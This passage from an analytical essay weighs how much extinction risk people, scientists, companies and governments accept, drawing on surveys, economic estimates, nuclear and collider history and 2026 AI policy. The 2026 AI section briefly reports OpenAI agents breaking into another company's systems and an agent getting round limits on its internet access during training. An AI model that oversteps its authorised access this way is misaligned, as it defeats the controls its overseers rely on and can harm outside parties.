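Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's "very highest priority". The median answer was 30% among 185 Americans and 40% among 143 people in China. The two groups' median estimates of the actual risk were 5% and 15%, respectively.

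The Americans surveyed thought the world should spend a median of 11% of its income on reducing extinction risk, compared with the 2% they believed it spends now. Their answers don't show that they find a 29% risk of extinction acceptable, because a person can want governments to spend heavily on a 5% risk and still put healthcare first.

The thresholds are also unstable. In another experiment, with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. This lowered their median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it did not change how they ranked extinction against healthcare, education and other issues. In the first American survey, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority, yet 71% gave a threshold above their own estimate of the risk. At least a third therefore gave both of these contradictory answers.

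### Estimating γ from behaviour

Economists prefer to infer attitudes from what people do with their own money. In each method, they observe a choice and calculate the γ that would make it optimal.

Insurance studies give the least consistent results. In 2010, Justin Sydnor found that typical American homeowners paid about $100 a year to lower their deductible from $1,000 to $500. Fewer than 5% claimed in a given year, so the extra cover was worth less than $25 on average. For someone with $100,000 in wealth and a 4% chance of a claim, that choice implies a γ of more than 200. In a 2007 study of car insurance in Israel, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that the median driver was almost risk-neutral, while a minority was extremely cautious. The high figures illustrate the problem Rabin identified with small stakes.

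Investments involve larger sums. If shares return 6% a year more than safe assets, with volatility of 18%, an investor who keeps 60% of her savings in shares behaves as if γ were about 3. The size of the premium implies a much higher γ. In the standard model, the premium equals γ multiplied by the covariance between share prices and consumption. Consumption varies much less than share prices, so explaining the 6% premium in American historical data requires a γ of roughly 25. Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott called this the equity premium puzzle in 1985, and economists still disagree about the solution.

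Studies of labour supply suggest lower values of γ. A pay rise makes an hour of work earn more, but it also makes people richer, so each extra dollar matters less. For people with no other income, the two effects cancel when γ = 1, leaving their hours unchanged, while a higher γ would lead them to work less. Raj Chetty combined 33 studies in 2006 and found an average γ of about 1. For γ to exceed 2, pay rises would have to reduce working hours more sharply than any of the studies found.

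Health choices show how much people will pay for safety as they grow richer. On Jones's scale, if the income of someone with γ = 2 rises by 10%, she should value her life about 23% more. Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy estimated in 2003 that the actual increase is 5% or 6%, which implies a γ below 0.5. However, Robert Hall and Jones used a γ of 2 in 2007 to explain why Americans spend a growing share of their income on health.

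A meta-analysis by Ali Elminejad, Tomas Havranek and Zuzana Irsova covers 1,021 estimates of relative risk aversion (γ), most of them based on how consumption responds to returns on savings. After correction for selective publication, the average is about 1 in general economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. The range of 1 to 3 in Jones's models is therefore reasonable for ordinary economic decisions, though not securely established. If γ were 25, the society's cutoff for a tenfold rise in consumption would be 0.7%.

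People may not have a single γ, since many buy both insurance and lottery tickets. *This Is the Way the World Ends* (2021) calls this a "bonds-and-bullets" strategy, in which people protect their basic needs and gamble on long shots with the rest. It argues that the same habit could lead societies to put off cutting emissions in the hope that geoengineering will rescue them.

Even a precise estimate of γ might not apply to transformative technology. It describes how the value of consumption changes within the range people have experienced, and nobody has lived in a society a hundred times richer than today's. Suppose two people have the same utility function, with γ = 2, until consumption reaches three times today's level. Above that level, one person's γ stays at 2 and the other's falls to 1. They would make the same choices at today's living standards. For a hundredfold rise in consumption,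 the first would accept a 14% risk of extinction and the second 23%. For infinite consumption, the first would still accept only 14%, but the second would accept any risk below 100%.

Financial choices give no information about how bad extinction is. A person's willingness to pay for her own safety gives some, but it is weak evidence of what she thinks of everyone dying or how much risk she is willing to impose on others.

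### How much risk from AI people would accept

An estimate of risk is different from a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction might accept up to 15% and favour going ahead, while someone who estimates 1% might accept only 0.1% and want to stop. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median audience member estimated the danger at 70% after a Harvard discussion of AI risk. We can't infer from that number alone how much risk the audience would have tolerated.

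Recent surveys ask mostly about the likelihood of disaster or the pace of development, and very rarely about the highest acceptable probability. The closest questions give the following results:

- In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed that "regardless of the potential benefits, it would be wrong to create AI". These people reject an absolute ban, so their acceptable risk is presumably above zero, but it could be tiny.
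- The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, found that 73% of American adults supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. It also found that 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. Taken literally, the second answer implies a very low acceptable risk, though it leaves open what would count as proof.
- AI researchers were evenly divided between faster and slower development in AI Impacts' latest survey.

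The wording could matter here as much as it did in the disease experiment. A 2023 YouGov poll told people that technology leaders feared "profound risks to society and humanity" before asking them about a six-month pause. People might answer differently after hearing the case against restrictions, which AIPI (2026), in a report on a survey of American voters, summarises as a loss of economic gains and of strategic ground to China. Support for slower development may also come from worries about jobs or privacy rather than extinction.

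Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) claims that almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten risk of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. This is a journalist's comparison without survey data, but it seems right about planes, because a passenger gains little from one flight and can usually take another. Bostrom's dying patient might accept an operation with the same risk, so whether the comparison applies to AI depends on whether AI's benefits are more like those of a flight or a cure.

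A useful survey would have to state the benefits, the danger to other people, and what would happen if society waited. Haggstrom predicted that most people would find such a question absurd. Even if many refused to answer, the refusal rate would be worth knowing, since refusal could mean that they reject the trade-off altogether.

Behaviour is also hard to interpret. Growiec and Prettner point out that the heads of leading AI companies have mentioned risks of about 10% to 25% and continued to develop the technology. These executives may accept that much risk, or they may believe that competitors would create the same danger if they stopped.

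A 2008 experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues shows how a group can fail to prevent a disaster that nobody wants. Players in groups of six received €40 each and had ten rounds to contribute to a shared fund. If the fund fell short of €120, each player had a 90% chance of losing whatever they had kept. If everyone contributed €2 a round, each player would keep €20 for certain, whereas if nobody contributed, each would keep an average of €4. Even a risk-neutral player should have preferred the certain €20, but only half of the ten groups raised enough. In later versions, groups succeeded far more often when the players could communicate.

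Voters seem to rate the danger of AI highly but take little political interest in it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered American voters polled in May and June 2026 thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. The title overstates the result, because a voter can care about a danger without ranking it above the cost of living, especially if she doubts that politicians can do anything about it. Some people may also choose "likely" to express general unease.

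### Whether policy should follow these attitudes

The strongest argument for following public attitudes is consent, since people who would bear a risk of death usually have a say in whether to take it. Economists already use people's willingness to pay to put a monetary value on safety. Buchak and Pettigrew go further and argue that a decision-maker should give particular weight to the more cautious people affected.

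However, officials have sometimes misjudged what the public wants. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that people seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than a few severe ones. Some European safety rules are similarly cautious, requiring an accident ten times as deadly to be more than ten times as rare. Most of the experiments suggest that people would rather have a few severe accidents than many small ones, at least for everyday hazards. When Richard Posner, an American judge, estimated the cost of extinction in 2004, he valued each life at $28 million, a deliberately high figure meant to reflect the horror of the event. A planner who followed the road-safety experiment would value each life less as the number of deaths rose.

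Catastrophe aversion can also lead a planner to reject an option that everyone concerned prefers, as can aversion to variation in total utility, discussed under Harsanyi's theorem. Rheinberger and Treich conclude that it isn't clear whether society should be catastrophe-averse. But some people survive in most of their examples, and a planner who is neutral about the spread of deaths can still think extinction far worse because it ends humanity's future.

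The case for correcting public attitudes is that many rest on mistakes. Sunstein argues that people overestimate vivid dangers and that politicians respond to their fears. To illustrate the neglect of unlikely catastrophes, he compares a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with the certainty of 200 deaths. The expected number of deaths is the same. He would give priority to the first but worries that governments would put it last.

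In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) argue that films such as *The Terminator* have made people worry too much about AI. They assume that people have a limited capacity for worry, so fear of AI leaves less for climate change. But they cannot show that the worry is excessive without estimating how likely an AI catastrophe is, and they don't. Also, 6% of voters name AI as a leading issue, which suggests that it takes up little of that capacity.

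In a survey reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This may be because learning about safety research makes people more worried, or because worried people are more likely to learn about it.

Correcting a mistaken probability is easier to justify than correcting an attitude. Coleman and colleagues gave some of their subjects a short course in expected-value reasoning and told them to apply it. The course did not change how they ranked extinction against other issues or how high they thought the risk would have to be to make it the top priority, but it lowered their median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5%. The course taught one theory of rational choice, which a person who follows Buchak could reasonably reject.

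A government could correct factual errors without prescribing an attitude to risk. It could explain the benefits, dangers and alternatives to a representative group of citizens, describe the same choice in several ways, and ask how much risk they would accept. Answers that stayed the same across the descriptions would be a better basis for policy than any single poll.

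## Decisions taken about dangerous technologies

Survey respondents face no consequences for giving a cautious or a bold answer. Since the 1940s, scientists, companies and governments have had to make real decisions about technologies that some informed people thought might cause a global catastrophe. Their choices show how much risk they accepted, but their reasons usually combine volatility preference with beliefs about the odds and fear of rivals.

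### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing energy that would spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos Laboratory, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. The potential benefit was getting the bomb before Nazi Germany did.

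Hans Bethe calculated that an atomic bomb was extremely unlikely to ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. But Wiescher and Langanke (2024) point out in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not rule it out. The physicists tested the first bomb in July 1945 without those measurements.

The following year, Teller and two colleagues wrote up the argument in a classified report. A fire in the air can spread only if fusion releases energy faster than the hot air radiates it away. They deliberately exaggerated how easily nitrogen fuses and still found that the losses always exceeded the gains. The ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees, but a bomb heats the air to only a few million. Experiments at Oak Ridge in the 1950s showed that fusion was even less likely than Teller and his colleagues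 had assumed.

Accounts of the project often credit Compton with a numerical limit on the risk. There are two versions, and both go back to a 1959 article by the writer Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he would proceed only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. According to Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he approved the test after calculating odds slightly below one in three million. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 6,900 expected deaths, and a one-in-three-million chance means about 770. Bethe later wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been "no chance whatever" of ignition.

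If Compton did set such a limit, it was far stricter than Jones's method would recommend. Suppose life was worth 6 units on Jones's scale, but only 3 under Nazi rule, and the bomb lowered the chance of a Nazi victory by just one percentage point. That benefit, 0.03 units, would justify an extinction risk of about 0.5%, more than 1,600 times Compton's supposed limit. Someone who gives great weight to future generations could defend the stricter limit. Buck also quoted Compton as preferring Nazi slavery to any chance of ending mankind, which, taken literally, would have ruled out the test.

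Germany surrendered two months before the test. That removed the original reason for hurrying, but the project's leaders went ahead.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the US government tested a thermonuclear bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its planners expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Fallout made nearby islanders gravely ill, and the authorities evacuated 236 of them. It also contaminated 23 Japanese fishermen, one of whom died that September. Their boat was 14 miles outside the closed zone, which the navy had drawn to keep out spies, without considering health.

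*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the predicted range as 4 to 8 megatons. If the designers had been 95% sure of that range and had used a normal distribution for the logarithm of the yield, they would have given a yield of 15 megatons or more a chance of about 1 in 60 million. When something that improbable happens, the most likely explanation is that the model was wrong.

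Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call the usual explanation of the error false. According to that explanation, the designers had expected one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel to contribute almost nothing. Ord and colleagues repeat it, as does Nielsen (2026) in *Which Future?*. But modern calculations at Los Alamos, and an independent check at Livermore, showed that the neglected reactions added little to the yield. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other weakness in the original calculations and think the real cause may never be fully understood. Experts therefore seem to have misunderstood the cause of the error for about 70 years.

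Nielsen is glad that the physicists made their mistake in the Bravo calculation rather than the nitrogen one. Two cases can't establish an error rate, but they make it hard to believe that such calculations fail only one time in a million.

The people who made the decision bore little of the loss. The United States paid the fisherman's widow about $2,800, and the exposed islanders received nothing until the mid-1960s. When India's prime minister called for a halt to testing, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that the Soviet Union could break an agreement and eliminate the American lead. Public anger about Bravo nevertheless helped bring about the 1963 treaty banning tests in the atmosphere.

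### Colliders and the chance of a flawed argument

Particle colliders raised the same question, but their benefit was mainly scientific knowledge. Critics feared that collisions might create a black hole, or an exotic form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. The laboratories commissioned safety reviews from physicists, who found the danger negligible.

Ord and colleagues argue that such a review gives only the probability of disaster if its reasoning is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

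P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The second term dominates when the reported probability is very small. In the table, the first estimate is an example from Ord and colleagues, the second and third come from collider physicists, and the last is a typical figure for AI. The two middle columns are illustrative, though Ord and colleagues get 0.3% for the second row by assuming a 1-in-10,000 chance of error in each of the argument's roughly 30 steps.

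| Reported risk | Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 2 in a billion, per year | 0.3% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 330,000 |
| 1 in 10^40 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.99% |

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) uses a figure of 1 in 10^40, from a physicist's spoken remarks about black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, to show why courts can't take such numbers at face value. Changing the figure to 1 in 10^400 would make no difference to the overall risk.

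The 1999 study in the second row shows that flaws do occur. It supported the safety case for a collider at Brookhaven, near New York, and relied on the fact that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in space without destroying the stars. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in this reasoning. People can only ever find themselves on a planet that has survived, so their own planet's survival is weak evidence that such collisions are safe. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument with data on when planets form, and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion a year. This bound was lower than the old one, so correcting the flaw did not reveal a danger.

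Several independent arguments are much better than one. The main review for the Large Hadron Collider, published in 2008, had three:

- Well-supported theories imply that tiny black holes would decay at once.
- A stable black hole could be dangerous in a collider, yet harmless when cosmic rays made it, only if it lost its electric charge quickly. It probably couldn't do that without also being able to decay.
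- If black holes were stable and neutral after all, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

If each argument had a 1% chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. The arguments share some physics and have the same two authors, so the true chance is probably higher.

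Ord and colleagues thought that this review should not settle the question. If the argument had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to keep expected deaths below 1,000, and they saw no good reason to be confident that it was. But there is no good reason to assume a much higher chance either, and their conclusion depends heavily on this figure. CERN, the European laboratory that runs the collider, switched it on that September and used it to discover the Higgs boson in 2012.

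Whether the collider was worth the risk depends almost entirely on how much one trusts the physics, and volatility preference matters little. On Jones's scale, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is worth taking for a permanent rise in consumption of about six parts in a million, or about $600 million a year for the whole world. This holds for every γ, because the gain is too small for diminishing utility to affect it, and using Buchak's r(p) = p² only doubles the figure. If the risk is one in a billion, $600,000 a year is enough.

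One could object that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it is just as likely to do so. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the worry about tiny probabilities doesn't apply to AI because the claimed probabilities are much larger. A small chance of error hardly changes a 10% estimate (see the last row of the table), but a large chance of error could raise or lower it substantially.

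### Pauses in biology

In July 1974, a group of molecular biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the results might spread disease. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met the following February at Asilomar in California. Although they had no estimate of the risk, they agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for experiments with greater possible danger, and to put off the most hazardous ones.

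The US National Institutes of Health turned this into rules in 1976, then relaxed them as years passed without the feared harm. By 1978, researchers had made human insulin in bacteria. The pause delayed research by a few months and gave scientists time to work out precautions, so even a risk-neutral person could have supported it. It was also easy to organise, since few laboratories could do the work and most of them relied on public money.

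Experiments that make viruses more contagious or more deadly, known as gain-of-function research, have caused a longer dispute. Supporters say the work helps scientists recognise dangerous strains and prepare vaccines, while critics fear an accidental pandemic. In 2014, the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work on influenza in a single laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who ran one of these laboratories, replied that with his precautions the expected rate was less than one pandemic in 33 billion years.

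Fouchier's figure is more than twice the age of the universe, and the argument about flawed calculations applies to it. If there is a 1% chance that his reasoning is wrong and the critics' lower figure is right, the risk is about one in a million a year, roughly 30,000 times his estimate.

The US government stopped funding gain-of-function work on influenza and two coronaviruses in October 2014. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for the riskiest projects. In 2024 the Biden administration announced a broader policy, due to start in May 2025. That month President Trump ordered another funding pause and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy, but they missed the deadline. American policy has alternated between funding this research and pausing it, while estimates of the risk still differ as much as they did before.

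A dangerous technology is easiest to refuse before anyone has much to lose by refusing. "Confronting risks of mirror life", a 2024 paper, warned against mirror bacteria and recommended that funders not support their creation. Kate Adamala, who co-wrote it, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

### AI companies and the US government in 2026

Developers give up much more by holding back in AI. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge, and under its new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). If two equally advanced companies both followed this rule, neither would have to pause.

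Companies still stopped some work when they saw specific problems. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July, OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In early September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cyber capabilities, but restricted the most dangerous of those capabilities.

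A second pause went further. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got round limits on its internet access during a training run. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

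OpenAI's safety framework uses capability levels as triggers, so these decisions don't reveal what probability of catastrophe the company would accept. They do show that it will give up weeks of progress, and at least one product launch, after a visible failure. A danger that gave no warning would not have led to the same response.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for wider restraint in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. This was the only one of the three steps it could take alone, and probably the one where it would lose the least ground to rivals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match the commitment, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta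 implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

President Trump declined to slow AI development, saying that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). Three days later he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary, non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The year before, he had halted funding for dangerous virus research. His government's attitude to volatility therefore seems to vary by technology. The government expects much more from AI than from virus research, and it has more to fear from falling behind in AI.

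### Rivals and unshared losses

A developer that cares about everyone can still knowingly accept more risk than society should. Suppose that success with AI would multiply consumption by ten and γ is 2, so society should accept at most a 13% risk of extinction. A careful developer could launch at a 15% risk. If it waits and nobody else launches first, there is an 80% chance that a careless rival will launch at a 20% risk, which amounts to a 16% risk of extinction from the rival.

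| What happens | Total extinction risk | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody launches | 0% | 6.00 |
| The careful developer holds back | 16% | 5.62 |
| The careful developer launches and the rival gives up | 15% | 5.87 |
| The careful developer launches and the rival may still follow | 29% | 4.93 |

Everyone would be best off if neither developer launched. But if the careful developer can't stop its rival by agreement and can end the race by winning it, launching is better than holding back as long as the rival's chance of launching is above 28%. Two developers who each believed they were the careful one would both reach this conclusion.

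Competition between countries can raise the acceptable risk further. If a country thinks that losing the race would leave it dominated by a rival, which it values at 4 units instead of today's 6, its cutoff rises from 13% to 42%. Its rival can reason the same way. Neither country needs to enjoy risk to accept the gamble, because each is comparing it with losing the race.

Losses that fall on others have a similar effect. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026) explains that human survival is a global public good, so a country that pays to protect it bears the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit. Lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 saves 80,000 lives on average, of which about 3,400 are American. If each life is worth $10 million, a US government that counted only its own citizens would pay up to $34 billion for a measure worth $800 billion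 to the world. Companies have even less reason to pay, since limited liability caps their losses and their rivals can copy much of what they learn about safety.

### The unilateralist's curse

Dangerous technologies can also go ahead when nobody is selfish or reckless, because if many people can each take an action alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in 2016 and called it the unilateralist's curse.

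Suppose a technology is harmful on balance, and each laboratory that could build it has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one builds it is 41% with five laboratories, 65% with ten and 88% with twenty. If ten laboratories agreed to build it only if a majority judged it beneficial, the chance would fall to about 1 in 7,000.

In practice, the errors are not fully independent, because researchers read the same papers and may make the same mistakes. Ten laboratories that always made the same error would together be no more dangerous than one. But people who start AI companies are probably more optimistic than those who decide not to, which makes the problem worse. Nielsen expects many organisations to build virus-designing AI models with few or no safeguards, whatever safeguards become possible.

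The curse can also block useful technologies. If any one of ten bodies could veto a beneficial technology, and each had a 10% chance of opposing it by mistake, the group would block it 65% of the time. Majority decisions avoid both problems, but competitors or hostile governments may not agree to be bound by them.

### Whether restraint by one side raises the total risk

The Joint Chiefs in 1954 and Anthropic in 2026 gave much the same reason for not stopping alone, namely that a less scrupulous rival would take the lead. In the example with two developers, holding back raises the risk of extinction slightly, from 15% to 16%, but only if the careful developer's launch would replace the careless one's. If the careless developer may still launch afterwards, the careful developer's launch nearly doubles the total risk.

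It also depends on the rival being likely to launch. If that chance is below 75%, holding back lowers the risk of extinction even if a careful launch would end the race. A developer has an obvious interest in believing the chance is higher, and its own progress may be the reason the rival continues.

The history of biological weapons gives some support to both sides. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and most major powers agreed to ban such weapons in 1972. The Soviet Union signed the ban but secretly expanded its programme, and in 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from one of its facilities killed at least 66 people. American restraint did not prevent the Soviet expansion or the accident. But it is far from clear that a continued American programme would have made the Soviet one smaller, and two large programmes would have meant more chances for an accident.

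Atmospheric nuclear tests were easier to control because other countries could detect them from a distance. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, which were much harder to verify. An agreement to slow AI would likewise need a way to check who was training large models.

### What only survivors can observe

No historical record could include a decision that ended in human extinction, because nobody would have survived to write it. Suppose humanity has taken ten decisions that risked extinction. Its chance of surviving all ten was 99% if each carried a 0.1% risk, and 11% if each carried a 20% risk. An observer on another planet who saw humanity survive would therefore have good evidence that the risks were small. On Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning, survival is much weaker evidence for people on Earth, who could not have observed any other outcome. Philosophers disagree about how much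 to discount it.

Accidents that leave most people alive don't have this problem. We can therefore learn more about how often experts and institutions fail from Castle Bravo and the anthrax release than from the absence of any extinction so far. These accidents are weaker evidence of how often such failures would kill everyone.

Famous cases are also a biased sample, because they include only decisions where somebody noticed the danger and wrote it down. Nielsen lists asbestos, leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer among inventions that people adopted with good intentions and little resistance. Nobody consciously accepted a wide range of possible outcomes in those cases, so they rarely appear in histories of difficult decisions.

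A single good outcome doesn't show that people were right to take a risk. The 1945 nuclear test turned out to have no chance of igniting the atmosphere. But if the chance had been 10%, the test would most likely have ended the same way, and the physicists would have looked just as prudent.
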